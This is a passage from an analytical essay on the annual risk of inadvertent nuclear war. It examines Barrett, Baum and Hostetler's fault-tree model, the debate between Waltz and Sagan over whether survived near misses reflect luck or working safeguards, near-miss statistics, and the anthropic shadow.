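where xᵢ is the yearly rate of alarms of kind i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of the jth condition that such an alarm must meet. If serious alarms occurred once a year, officers promoted one in fifty, and leaders launched in one in ten of those cases, the rate would be 1 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2 per cent a year. The chance of at least one war in a year is 1 − e⁻ˣ, which is almost the same as x when x is small.

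### The numbers that go in

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) lists many of the inputs. It uses a range for most of them because the evidence does not support a single value.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level alarms, per country | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD, 1977–1983 |
| Serious alarms, per country | None or two a year | NORAD, 1977–1983 |
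| Chance that a crisis begins | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuba, 1962 |
| Average time to explain a low-level alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Wallace and colleagues |
| Chance that a leader launches in a calm period | One in three on average | One known case |
| Chance that a leader launches in a crisis | One in two on average | No known cases |

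The low-level alarms were mostly routine. Marsh explains that NORAD called these conferences whenever it changed the position or settings of its sensors, and that Soviet test launches set off others. So 255 alarms in a year should not be counted as 255 near misses. There were only two serious alarms in each of three years and none in the other four, which fits the six false alarms that Marsh dates to 1978, 1979 and 1980.

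A weakness of the range for crises is that its most likely value is Hellman's rate for major crises, but its maximum is his rate for events that could have started one. That maximum raises the average chance of a crisis to about 2.7 per cent a year.

For nuclear terrorism, Barrett and colleagues start from the survey of experts by Senator Lugar's office. They also need the probabilities that an attack happens in the United States or Russia, that it looks like a missile attack, and that officers promote the alarm. They have no data for these, so they give each a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. Even with these generous assumptions, terrorism adds little. In the median estimate, it causes alarms at the level of a missile attack conference with a frequency of 0.06 per cent a year, compared with 1 per cent for the usual causes.

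### The results

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing a value for every input at random from its range. They did this under two assumptions about calm periods. Under "Danger Calm", a leader might believe a false alarm at any time, and under "Safe Calm", only in a crisis.

| Annual probability of inadvertent war | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
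| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of runs combined several high values and produced very high risks. In both cases the most likely values lie near the bottom of the range. Quoting only the 2 per cent mean omits the fact that half the runs gave less than 0.9 per cent.

Calm periods account for about half of the mean risk in the Danger Calm case. With a 2.7 per cent chance of a crisis each year and an average length of 21.5 days, the two countries spend only 0.16 per cent of the time in crisis. There are therefore about 600 calm days for every day in crisis, each with about 1/600 of the risk of a crisis day. The two columns differ mainly in whether they assume a leader could ever believe a false alarm on a calm day, and the alarm counts are not enough to show which assumption is right.

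### One chance in three

No officer or leader has yet taken the last steps in the fault tree by mistake, so Barrett and colleagues could not estimate them by counting failures. They instead use the uniform prior behind Laplace's rule of succession. If a step could have failed n times but never did, the posterior is

f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ.

Its mean is 1/(n + 2).

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler count one case of a leader deciding whether to launch in a calm period, the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995, when President Yeltsin reportedly considered a response and did not launch. With n = 1, the mean probability of launch is 1/3. They count no cases during a crisis, so the mean there is 1/2.

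These numbers are very high, implying that if ten leaders in calm periods each received a false warning at the highest level, about three would start a nuclear war. Nobody has found evidence that leaders are so ready to launch. The figure is high because a single case barely changes a uniform prior, and the posterior's 90 per cent range runs from about 3 to 78 per cent. Assuming instead a one in a hundred chance that a leader would launch in a calm period, the same alarms would give a calm-period risk about thirty times lower.

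Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their method is better at giving a range than a best estimate, and that its shortcomings may be most obvious in how it treats the decision to launch. That is a good reason to read the 2 per cent as the result of admitting ignorance about leaders, and to be careful when comparing it with estimates from people who thought they knew something about leaders.

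### A simplified calculation

A calculation with one average value for each input illustrates how the numbers combine, but it leaves out much of the published model, including terrorism.

In calm periods, each country has an average of 3/7 × 2, or 0.86, serious alarms a year, which makes 1.71 for both. Barrett and colleagues assume that the warning systems have worked in much the same way since 1975, so by 2012 there would have been about 63 serious alarms in 37 years. If officers promoted none of them, the estimated chance of promotion is 1/(63 + 2), or about 1.5 per cent. The annual risk is then

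1.71 × 1/65 × 1/3 ≈ 0.9 per cent.

This is close to the difference of 1 percentage point between the published means for Danger Calm and Safe Calm.

The crisis calculation also needs the chance that a low-level alarm is still unexplained when leaders have to decide. If explaining an alarm takes y minutes on average and leaders have w minutes, Barrett and colleagues put this chance at e^(−w/y). With y = 3.5 and their most likely decision times under launch on warning, it takes these values:

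| Apparent attack | Country warned | Decision time | Chance still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Russia | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Land-based missiles | United States | 20 minutes | 0.3% |
| Submarine missiles | Russia | Almost none | Nearly 100% |
| Submarine missiles | United States | 3 minutes | 40% |

The NORAD data contain an average of 143 low-level alarms a year. If half of them seem to show submarine missiles, the two countries together would have about 100 unexplained alarms in a year of continuous crisis, or about six in a crisis of average length. They are in crisis only 0.16 per cent of the time, so the long-run average is 0.16 unexplained alarms a year, including the few serious alarms. Multiplying this by a 1/65 chance of promotion and a 1/2 chance of launch gives about a 0.12 per cent chance of a launch each year.

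The published mean for crises is 1 per cent, about eight times higher. The gap probably arises because the model draws the yearly number of serious alarms at random, with a four in seven chance of drawing zero. A run with no serious alarms has no record of officers declining to promote them, so its estimated chance of promotion is one half instead of 1/65. If this explanation is right, the model's highest risks come from runs with no serious alarms. The crisis risk in such a run would be around 4 per cent a year, enough to raise the average substantially.

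The finding of Wallace and colleagues allows a rough comparison. If the chance of a crisis is 2.7 per cent a year, the chance of a severe false alarm during it is 50 per cent, and the chance that a leader then launches is also 50 per cent, the chance of a launch is about 0.7 per cent a year. This is nearer to the published mean, but it is hardly independent support, because Barrett and colleagues took several inputs from the same earlier model.

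The model's most useful result also follows from the decision times. Barrett and colleagues tested what would happen if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts and each believed the other had done so. Leaders would then have about as much time to respond to any apparent missile attack as to one from land. In the illustration, the rate of unexplained low-level alarms during a crisis would fall from about 100 a year to two. In the published model, the median risk falls from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year, or from 0.3 to 0.03 per cent if leaders would launch only in a crisis.

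They also tested a proposal by Pavel Podvig to take forces off alert for part of the time without letting the other side know when. If both countries did this half the time, the median risk would fall by about half. Such comparisons are more reliable than the estimate of annual risk, because an error in the estimated chance that leaders launch affects the figures before and after the change in much the same way.

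### Why fewer past alarms hardly lower the estimate

NORAD stopped releasing its alarm figures in the mid-1980s, so Barrett and colleagues tested how the risk would change if alarms had been rarer than in 1977–1983. In the model, halving the number of alarms cuts the risk by less than half, because fewer past alarms raise the estimated chance that officers will promote the next one.

The calm-period illustration shows how strong the effect can be:

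| Serious alarms compared with 1977–1983 | Total in 37 years | Chance of promotion | Annual risk in calm periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 63 | 1.5% | 0.87% |
| Half | 32 | 3.0% | 0.85% |
| One tenth | 6 | 12% | 0.68% |

Cutting the number of alarms by nine tenths lowers the estimate by less than a quarter, because each harmless alarm has two effects that nearly cancel. It raises the estimated rate of alarms, but it also lowers the estimated chance that officers will promote a false warning, since it is one more occasion on which they did not.

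No alarm was promoted to a leader in 37 years. Applying the rule of succession directly to those years gives a probability of 1/39, or 2.6 per cent, a year for an alarm that reaches a leader, the same figure as the detailed calculation. In calm periods, then, the alarm data add almost nothing to a count of years without a promotion, and the fault tree mainly contributes the extra factor of one third for the decision to launch.

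Fixing the sensors could still reduce the risk. Barrett and colleagues varied the alarm rate for the whole period from 1975 to 2012, so a lower rate also meant that officers had been tested less often. If there really were 63 harmless alarms and engineers now halved the rate, the chance of promotion would stay at 1/65 and the risk in calm periods would fall by half, to about 0.44 per cent a year.

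### Counting the Norwegian rocket

Barrett and colleagues treat the 1995 alarm inconsistently. They count it as the one case in which a warning reached a leader who then declined to launch, yet they estimate the chance of promotion with a formula that assumes no alarm has ever reached a leader.

Counting the rocket in both places would double the illustration's chance of promotion to 2/65 and raise the calm-period risk to about 1.7 per cent a year. Podvig's doubts about Yeltsin's briefcase would support leaving it out of both, which returns the chance of launch to one half and gives a risk of 1.3 per cent. The published treatment gives 0.9 per cent, lower than either consistent choice. Barrett noted in 2016 that the historical evidence does not clearly show that top Russian leaders thought the rocket was a submarine missile. The treatment of one doubtful incident can therefore change the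 calm-period estimate by a factor of about two.

### The check against thirty-seven years

Barrett and colleagues compared their estimate with the record from 1975 to 2012. Those 37 years without a war by false alarm give a 95 per cent upper bound of 8 per cent a year on the risk, and their mean estimate is well below that. They admit that many readers will find this bound too high to be a very useful test.

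The test is weak. If the risk of war is 2 per cent a year, the chance of 37 years without war is 47 per cent. At 7 per cent a year, the top of the model's range, the chance is about 7 per cent, which still passes. Extending the record to 2026 lowers the highest annual risk that passes only to 5.7 per cent. The test is also not fully independent of the model, because the estimates for promotion and launch already rely on the fact that no false alarm has led to war.

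Barrett and colleagues also point out that their median of 0.9 per cent is close to Hellman's estimate of 1 per cent, though they grant that his covers nuclear war from all sources and theirs covers only false alarms. If both figures were right, wars that begin when a leader knowingly escalates a crisis would add almost nothing to the risk, although Hellman thinks the Cuban crisis might have ended in such a war. They also took their crisis rate from Hellman.

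### Soviet alarms and other assumptions

No Soviet or Russian equivalent of NORAD's yearly counts is public, so Barrett and colleagues assume that the Soviet system had the same alarm rates as the American one and roughly the same three stages. They compare Petrov's 1983 alarm to a threat assessment conference that went no further, and the Norwegian rocket incident to a missile attack conference.

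The 63 alarms in the illustration are thus an extrapolation from six American ones. An error in the Soviet number would matter little in calm periods, because the alarm rate and the chance of promotion offset each other. It would matter more if Soviet officers were quicker than Americans to pass a doubtful warning upwards, and the NORAD data cannot show whether they were. Some differences are known, and the appendix cites a study of Russian forces which found that their system could send a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, although the criteria might then be stricter and the tracking time longer.

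The model also treats alarms as independent of crises and of each other. This probably leads it to underestimate the risk during crises, because false alarms clustered during the Cuban crisis. Barrett and colleagues note that terrorist attacks may not be independent of crises either, since terrorists might time an attack for a moment of high tension. On the other hand, they think their crisis rate may be too high for the years since the Cold War, and that the Lugar survey probably exaggerated the risk of terrorism because of how its choices were worded.

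Barrett, Baum and Hostetler do not claim to know which errors are larger. Their wide uniform priors push the estimate up, while leaving out many of the ways a warning system could fail pushes it down. They advise readers to give less weight to specific values than to ranges and overall trends.

### Barrett's later paper

In his RAND paper, Barrett draws three fault trees but puts no annual probability on any of them. One is a simplified version of the 2013 tree that leaves out nuclear terrorism. Another covers a conventional war near Russia in which American forces cross a line that Russia considers grounds for using nuclear weapons. Barrett calls this inadvertent because nobody intended to cross the line. It falls outside the narrower definition used here because Russia would not wrongly believe it was already under nuclear attack.

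The paper also shows how quickly the 2013 assumptions could go out of date. The Soviet Union and then Russia had eight or nine early-warning satellites in high elliptical orbits between 1987 and 1996, and one more in a fixed position above the equator. From 2014 until November 2015 Russia had no working early-warning satellites, so it could not use them to check what its radars reported. It then had one. Barrett suggests that once Russia has enough satellites, the United States could help by keeping its submarines where those satellites can watch for launches. He also suggests that it could let Russia put sensors near American missile silos.

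Barrett's remaining tree concerns Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand, which would let Russia retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. Western analysts disagree about how much of it the Soviet Union put into service. By most accounts, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear explosion and it lost contact with the leadership, an officer in a bunker could launch without further orders. A terrorist bomb in Moscow might meet both conditions, and so might a meteor that exploded nearby while communications were down. About eight asteroids a year explode with the force of at least a kiloton of TNT, and in October 1990 American satellites recorded one over the Pacific as a possible nuclear explosion. The Department of Defense took several months to identify it.

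Perimeter could nevertheless make a false alarm from satellites or radars less dangerous. A leader who trusts it to retaliate after his death has less reason to launch before he is sure an attack is real. If an analyst added a branch for Perimeter to the 2013 tree, they would therefore also have to lower the chance that Russian leaders launch on warning, or the total would be too high.

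## Whether a survived near miss shows danger or working safeguards

In Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's model, every harmless false alarm counts as evidence that officers will stop the next one. Other writers see these alarms as warnings. Weiner (2023) describes both views. On the first, deterrence fails "safe" because cooler heads prevail and technical safeguards work when something goes wrong, so states can tolerate occasional problems for the sake of security. On the second, it was a coincidence that no accident or misunderstanding led to nuclear use. Weiner credits this argument about luck to Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris.

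Both sides can accept the same list of near misses, because they disagree about how likely each one was to escalate. If safeguards explain the survivals, that probability was close to zero nearly every time, whereas if luck explains them, it was substantial at least a few times. An outcome can be lucky in this sense without being improbable. Someone who pulls the trigger once at Russian roulette has a five in six chance of surviving, and is still lucky to survive. Armed Forces Journal's *Luck in war*, which finds luck at work in two Cold War crises, uses the word interchangeably with "contingency".

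### The case for caution and safeguards

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the most confident version of the first view. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), subtitled "More May Be Better", he welcomed a gradual spread of the bomb to more countries. Arms Control Wonk (2009) lists among his main claims that nuclear weapons make states cautious, especially weak ones. He argued that leaders do not need to be clever or even very rational to see that a nuclear war would ruin them, and that the mere possibility of retaliation is enough to deter them. He concluded that the probability of major war between nuclear-armed states "approaches zero".

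In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, Waltz used the Cuban missile crisis as an example of this caution. In his theory, leaders become more careful as war comes nearer, so they try hardest to stop at the most dangerous moment of a crisis. After the Soviets shot down an American plane, for instance, Kennedy put off the air strike that his advisers had agreed on. If Waltz is right, judging the probability of escalation by how few steps remained would overstate it, because leaders are least willing to take the last steps.

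Waltz also thought a nuclear war would probably stay small. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, an article in the same magazine, describes his view as a world of "safety nets beneath safety nets", in which a few warheads would shock both sides into stopping. That argument concerns the risk of full-scale war and gives no reason to think a first use is less likely.

Some statistics support the idea that nuclear weapons make states careful with each other. Robert Steward, an officer in the Illinois Air National Guard, collects them in *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence* (2017). After 1946, nuclear-armed states made up less than 4 per cent of the world's states on average but took part in about 20 per cent of its wars. By his count, only one of those wars, between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999, had nuclear-armed states on both sides. A state's disputes turned into wars about a third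 as often after it acquired nuclear weapons as before.

Steward warns that other causes could explain this, such as trade and the wealth that most nuclear powers would lose in a war. The evidence is also fragile. He cites a statistical comparison by Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, in which pairs of states without nuclear weapons are 1.6 times as likely to fight as pairs in which both states have them, if Kargil isn't counted as a war. If it is counted, they are only about half as likely. Whether Kargil qualifies depends on roughly 100 battle deaths, and in both versions the margin of error includes no difference.

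In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), Bruno Tertrais reviewed the alleged nuclear crises and technical incidents since Nagasaki and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons had behaved prudently. He judged that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". His argument is most convincing for events like the false alarm of November 1979, which other sensors soon contradicted, and less convincing for B-59, where witnesses disagree about what the officers wanted to do.

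### The case for luck

Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz for years, grants in his chapter *More Will Be Worse* that leaders mean to behave rationally, but points out that large organisations carry out their decisions. These organisations follow routines, often settle for the first acceptable option, and pursue narrow targets at the expense of their real purpose. Their parts also compete with each other. Waltz's kind of deterrence requires arsenals that are not prone to accidental or unauthorised use. Optimists expect states to meet this requirement because doing so is plainly in their interest, but Sagan thinks this reason is very doubtful.

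Fear of war makes a president careful, but his caution can't stop a faulty chip from inserting the digit 2 into warning messages, or help with dangers he doesn't know about, such as the nuclear torpedoes on the Soviet submarines in 1962. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist who surveys the record in *Historical Case Study*, thinks top leaders have probably underestimated the risk of nuclear use, particularly from complicated warning systems during a crisis.

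Military officers may also want different things from their political leaders. Sagan expects officers to look more favourably on preventive war, because they are trained to focus on defeating the enemy and to leave the aftermath to politicians. Bennett repeats a story about General Curtis LeMay, who commanded America's nuclear bombers in the 1950s. LeMay told a government adviser that he would strike first if intelligence showed Soviet forces massing for an attack. When the adviser objected that this was against national policy, LeMay replied, "It's my policy. That's what I'm going to do." A list of incidents would leave this out because no near miss resulted, but it shows that a president's caution might have done little to prevent a nuclear strike in some circumstances.

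Sagan compares the Cold War to "walking across thin ice". The fact that two countries got across once is no reason for others to follow or for those two to keep walking. In *Sagan Responds*, a later exchange with Waltz, he still held that Waltz exaggerated how much nuclear weapons promote peace.

Pelopidas puts more weight on individuals. He co-wrote a 2014 Chatham House report, which concluded that the world "has, indeed, been lucky" and found that individual decisions, often in disobedience of protocol, had prevented disaster on several occasions. This is the best point on his side, because if a war failed to start because somebody broke the rules, the rules were not what kept the world safe.

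But human judgment can also be a safeguard. A later Chatham House paper (2022) says that people's judgment has frequently averted near misses, and both the American and Soviet systems put officers between the sensors and the leader for that purpose. Whether Petrov's decision was lucky depends on what other officers would have done in his position. Many might have shared his doubt that a real attack would involve so few missiles, but perhaps not all, with minutes to decide and their careers at stake.

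In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Pelopidas also argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger. If he is right, past survivals are a poor guide to the future, because leaders reassured by them may take greater risks in the next crisis. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he complains that scholars have not accounted for nuclear luck, although political and military leaders have long acknowledged it.

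Arms Control Wonk called the contest unfair to Waltz because a single nuclear war would prove him wrong. That is true if the question is whether deterrence can last for ever. But an estimate of the annual risk can be too high as well as too low, and each survival counts a little in Waltz's favour when we are estimating that risk.

### Three crises as three trials

Steward thinks nuclear war was a credible possibility in three crises: Cuba in 1962, Kargil, and the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. In each, he writes, a nuclear power prepared its forces for a possible nuclear strike. The United States went to its second-highest alert level in 1962, and Israel reportedly armed eight aircraft with nuclear weapons in 1973.

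He then treats each crisis as a Bernoulli trial, the statistician's name for an event with two possible outcomes and a fixed chance of each. If q is the escalation probability, the chance of surviving n crises is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

Bennett's survey has a longer list than Steward's, with twelve episodes in which top leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons. He counts an episode if, for example, a leader advocated nuclear use in a high-level meeting or put nuclear forces on alert during a crisis. The same formula applies to both lists:

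| Escalation probability | Chance of surviving 3 crises | Chance of surviving 12 crises |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 89% |
| 10% | 73% | 28% |
| 20% | 51% | 7% |
| 30% | 34% | 1.4% |

Steward points to the second row, which shows that even if one crisis in ten led to nuclear war, the world would still have had about a 70 per cent chance of getting through all three. Surviving three crises favours an escalation probability of 1 per cent per crisis over one of 30 per cent by only 2.8 to 1, and over one of 10 per cent by only 1.3 to 1. With twelve crises, the first ratio rises to 64 to 1.

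Steward concludes that the available data can't distinguish a nuclear war every 100 years from one every 10,000. The three crises he considers fell within about sixty years, or one every twenty. If such crises caused one war a century, a fifth of them would have to escalate, and the chance of surviving three would be 51 per cent. If they caused one war every 10,000 years, only one in 500 would escalate, and the chance of surviving three would be 99 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower rate by less than 2 to 1.

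Treating the crises as identical trials is convenient but hard to defend. In 1962 two superpowers confronted each other. In 1973 Israel was the only warring country with nuclear weapons, although the United States also raised its alert level. The two states that fought at Kargil had openly tested their nuclear weapons the year before. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), scholars tend to assume that nuclear crises share an underlying logic but disagree about what it is.

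Suppose instead that the Cuban crisis had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war and each of the other two had a one in a hundred chance. The chance of surviving all three would be 65 per cent, so the absence of nuclear war is consistent with these odds. The average risk over eighty-one years would be about 0.44 per cent a year, and nearly all of it would come from Cuba. Waltz could then be right about most crises even if Sagan is right about Cuba.

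### Why a longer list settles little

The survivals are only half of the evidence, because the near misses also show how often dangerous events begin. Suppose there were k near misses in T years, the world survived all of them, and a nuclear war can begin only from an event of this kind. The simplest estimate of their frequency is k/T a year. If every escalation probability was equally likely beforehand, the rule of succession gives an average of 1/(k + 2) after k survivals. Multiplying the two gives the annual risk:

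k/T × 1/(k + 2) = k / (T(k + 2)).

For the eighty-one years since 1945, the formula gives these values:

| Near misses, all survived | Frequency per year | Estimated escalation probability | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 33% | 0.41% |
| 3 | 0.037 | 20% | 0.74% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 8.3% | 1.03% |
| 30 | 0.37 | 3.1% | 1.16% |
| 100 | 1.23 | 1.0% | 1.21% |

Each new near miss raises the estimated frequency of near misses and lowers the estimated probability that one escalates, and on a long list the two effects almost cancel. Adding a thirty-first near miss to a list of thirty raises the estimated annual risk from 1.157 to 1.160 per cent. However long the list, the estimate stays below 1/T, which is 1.23 per cent when T is the eighty-one years without nuclear use. Applying the rule of succession directly to those years gives 1.20 per cent, so a long list of survived near misses produces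 about the same estimate as counting the years.

In Barrett and colleagues' model, cutting the number of false alarms by nine tenths hardly changed the risk in calm periods.

The low figures at the top of the table are no reason to feel safer. The estimate from one near miss is 0.41 per cent, about a third of the estimate from the clean record, but it assumes that wars can start in only one way and that the true frequency of near misses is exactly one in eighty-one years. With no known near misses, the same formula would give a risk of zero.

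The Jeffreys prior avoids this. It adds half an event to the count of near misses and half a success and half a failure to the record of escalation, which gives

(k + ½)/T × ½/(k + 1).

The annual risk is then 0.46 per cent for one near miss, 0.54 per cent for three and 0.61 per cent for thirty, so in this version the number of near misses barely matters after the first. Applying the Jeffreys prior to the count of years without nuclear use also gives 0.61 per cent.

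A list of sixty survived close calls shows that dangerous events are common, but it is also evidence that they rarely escalate. The list therefore doesn't establish whether the annual risk of nuclear war is high or low.

Bennett notes that governments have strong incentives to hide close calls, and he hopes a more complete list would help set a lower bound on the risk. But newly declassified incidents would raise the estimate very little unless they came closer to war than those already known.

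Evidence about how close each near miss came to war changes the estimate much more than evidence about how many there were. Steward lists three crises in eighty-one years. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance of leading to war, Bundy's odds for Cuba, the annual risk would be 0.04 per cent. If each had a one-in-three chance, the lower of Kennedy's figures, the annual risk would be 1.2 per cent, which is thirty-three times higher. By comparison, increasing the number of near misses from three to infinity would less than double the formula's estimate.

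The decades without nuclear war limit how close the near misses can have come to causing one. If thirty events had each had a one in three chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of surviving them all would be about one in 190,000. Baum and colleagues list 59 incidents that occurred after the Second World War. If the average probability of escalation across these incidents was above 5 per cent, the world had less than a 5 per cent chance of surviving them all, however unevenly the risk was spread among them. A few events may have come very close to nuclear war, but it isn't credible that most of the well-known ones did.

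### Judging how close an event came

The most obvious way to measure how close an event came to war is to count the barriers that remained. In 1983 Petrov's superiors, the high command and Andropov would all have had to accept the warning. However, it isn't always clear what the barriers were. In August 1991 the men who tried to overthrow the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. Bennett says they had some control over Soviet nuclear weapons for two days, and he calls this the most dangerous disruption of its kind to date. But he also cites reports that the briefcase contained communications equipment and no launch codes. If so, the plotters were further from being able to fire anything than their possession of the briefcase suggests.

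Even a correct count of barriers is reassuring only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose that three barriers stand between a false alarm and a launch, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail one time in 1,000. Now suppose that one alarm in ten happens during a crisis, when each barrier fails half the time, and that the barriers fail less often in calm periods, so that each still fails one time in ten overall. The chance that all three fail is then about 1.3 per cent, about thirteen times as high, and almost all of it comes from alarms during crises.

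According to Bennett, in a crisis forces are on higher alert, commanders remove some of the usual safeguards, there is less time to decide, and people are readier to believe that a warning is real. He thinks a false alarm in a calm period is unlikely to lead to nuclear use by itself, but may reveal a fault that would be much more dangerous in a crisis. A false alarm that came to nothing in a calm period is therefore good evidence about other calm periods but not about crises.

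What stopped the event also matters. In November 1979 officers checked a warning against other sensors, as the system required, and the same check would probably work again. When Charles Maultsby's U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union in 1962, the American and Soviet fighters never met. In one account of B-59, a signalling officer was blocking the stairs when Savitsky tried to get below to dive and ready the torpedo. Nobody can count on that kind of luck in another crisis. The 1979 alarm therefore supports Waltz and Tertrais's view that safeguards work, while the other two events better support Sagan and Pelopidas's view that the danger was real, though the B-59 case depends on the account of the stairs being accurate.

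The Yom Kippur War is harder to classify. According to Bennett, Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to authorise preparations for a demonstration explosion in case one became necessary, and she refused. This looks like a safeguard working well, because a civilian leader stopped a risky proposal when several more decisions were still needed before anything exploded. But Sagan warns that many states acquiring nuclear weapons have military governments, or civilian ones too weak to control their officers. Those states might accept the same proposal.

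Historians can also ask what would have happened if some detail had been different. Bennett recommends studying the contingency plans and standing orders in force at the time, since they show what people had prepared to do. He uses B-59 to show how hard this is. Arkhipov was reportedly the only one of three officers who argued against firing the torpedo. Bennett writes that this might mean the odds of nuclear use were one in three, or Arkhipov might usually have won such arguments. Historians would also need to know how close the other submarine commanders came to the same decision, and how the Americans would have responded to a nuclear torpedo. Bennett thinks some of this information will never be available and does not expect case studies to produce precise estimates.

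Counterfactual history is easy to bias. A writer can alarm readers by moving the 1980 chip failure into the middle of the Cuban crisis, or reassure them by replacing Savitsky with a calmer captain. A fair assessment has to include both kinds of change and how likely each was. The chip could have failed at any time, but periods as tense as October 1962 make up a tiny part of the record, so it was unlikely to fail during one.

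People are not good at judging what a near miss shows, even when they have all the facts. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked participants to rate the decisions of a fictional manager who had cut corners while preparing an unmanned spacecraft. Each participant read one of three outcomes: the mission went well, a design flaw caused a problem but the craft survived by chance, or the same flaw destroyed the craft. The manager's decisions were the same in every version. Participants rated him nearly as well after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and much worse after the failure.

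The participants gave the manager credit for surviving and largely ignored the news that his spacecraft had a dangerous flaw. In terms of the formula, they lowered the escalation probability without raising the frequency. In later experiments, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer if they saw it as one that almost happened.

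These experiments can't settle the dispute about nuclear weapons, because the participants were told that chance had saved the spacecraft. But they give a reason to distrust first impressions on both sides. An officer who has lived through several false alarms may become too relaxed about them, while someone who reads about the same alarms in a book on the brink of war may become too frightened.

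### Borrowing a ratio from industry

Another approach is to estimate the escalation probability from fields where accidents are common enough to count. Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophes, does this in his online essay *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*. He cites studies from several industries that found 50 to 100 near misses for every accident, and others that found 300, 600 or 3,000. He uses 100, reasoning that the fields with the lowest ratios will produce most of the catastrophes. He also estimates that the world has about one near miss a year, and concludes that a global catastrophe could happen in the next 50 to 100 years.

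One near miss a year and one catastrophe per hundred near misses do give an annual risk of 1 per cent, or 63 per cent over a century. But Turchin counts epidemics, passing asteroids and threats of war in Korea along with nuclear alarms, so his figure is not an estimate of the risk of nuclear war. The result also depends almost entirely on the ratio of near misses to catastrophes, and with 3,000 near misses per catastrophe, the annual risk would be 0.03 per cent.

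A reader who replied to the essay made the same point about nuclear weapons. He assumed that the world spends 63 years of each century in a cold war. With one near miss in each of those years and 100 near misses per catastrophe, he got a 63 per cent chance of nuclear winter per century. With one near miss every ten years and 3,000 near misses per catastrophe, he got 0.21 per cent. The first figure is actually the expected number of catastrophes, and the chance of at least one is about 47 per cent. Even with that correction, two sets of assumptions that Turchin's evidence allows give answers more than 200 times apart.

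Ratios do not transfer well between fields because they depend on what people count as a near miss. For the Concorde, the ratio was 57 to 1 if every tyre failure counts, but 6 to 1 if only those that pierced fuel tanks do. Turchin offers several definitions, each of which would give a different list. A near miss may be an event in which somebody broke safety rules and emergency measures prevented a disaster, one that participants thought very dangerous, or one in which some but not all of the causes of a catastrophe came together. He also sets aside miraculous escapes, such as a bullet that jams in the barrel, because they were much more likely to end in disaster. This distinction is sensible, but it means that no single ratio can cover every near miss.

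The ratio also rises when a factory encourages its workers to report more near misses, even if the factory is no safer. Bennett points out that airlines and anaesthetists have greatly reduced their accidents by studying incidents, but that they had enough cases to learn from, and deliberate harm in their fields was rare or preventable at a reasonable cost. Neither condition holds for nuclear war, which a leader may start on purpose. Factory accident figures also include no step comparable to a president deciding to launch after a false alarm.

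Another reply to the essay was that the world has changed too much since the 1950s for old near misses to mean anything. Turchin answered that such events still happen, such as the Norwegian rocket in 1995 and the standoff between India and Pakistan in 2001. He thinks they are a rough measure of how careful humanity generally is. His answer is a fair defence of counting near misses, but it does not justify the ratio.

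Turchin's argument is weakest on secrecy. He suggests in the discussion that the public knows about only one in ten of the near misses involving nuclear weapons. If there were ten a year and one in a hundred led to nuclear war, the annual risk would be nearly 10 per cent, and the chance of surviving the eighty-one years since 1945 would be about one in 3,400. For the risk to be 1 per cent a year, only about one near miss in 1,000 could lead to war. Anyone who thinks there have been many hidden near misses therefore has to accept that the average one is much less dangerous than Turchin assumes.

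## Whether survivors can trust their own record

Every estimate so far has treated the eighty-one years without nuclear use as evidence about the risk. Some people object that survivors can't reason this way. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to look back, so anyone who does will find no such war, whether the risk was high or low. *We live in the luckiest timeline*, an online essay that uses the Cuban missile crisis as an example, concludes that survival gives "basically zero insight" into the probability of such disasters. Pelopidas also complains of a "survivability bias" in nuclear scholarship.

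*Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), a blog post about mutually assured destruction, illustrates the objection with a demon who tosses a coin and kills everyone if the coin lands tails. Anybody who sees the result will see heads, so seeing heads seems to be no evidence of whether the coin is fair. This is observation selection, the bias that occurs when some outcomes would leave fewer observers, or none, to record them.

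### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, turned the objection into a formula. They were thinking mainly of natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and the eruptions of supervolcanoes. Let P be the probability that a disaster strikes in some period, and Q the probability that humanity survives it. The probability that survivors have such a disaster in their past is then

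PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Dividing P by this gives the factor by which survivors would underestimate the risk if they relied on their own history:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

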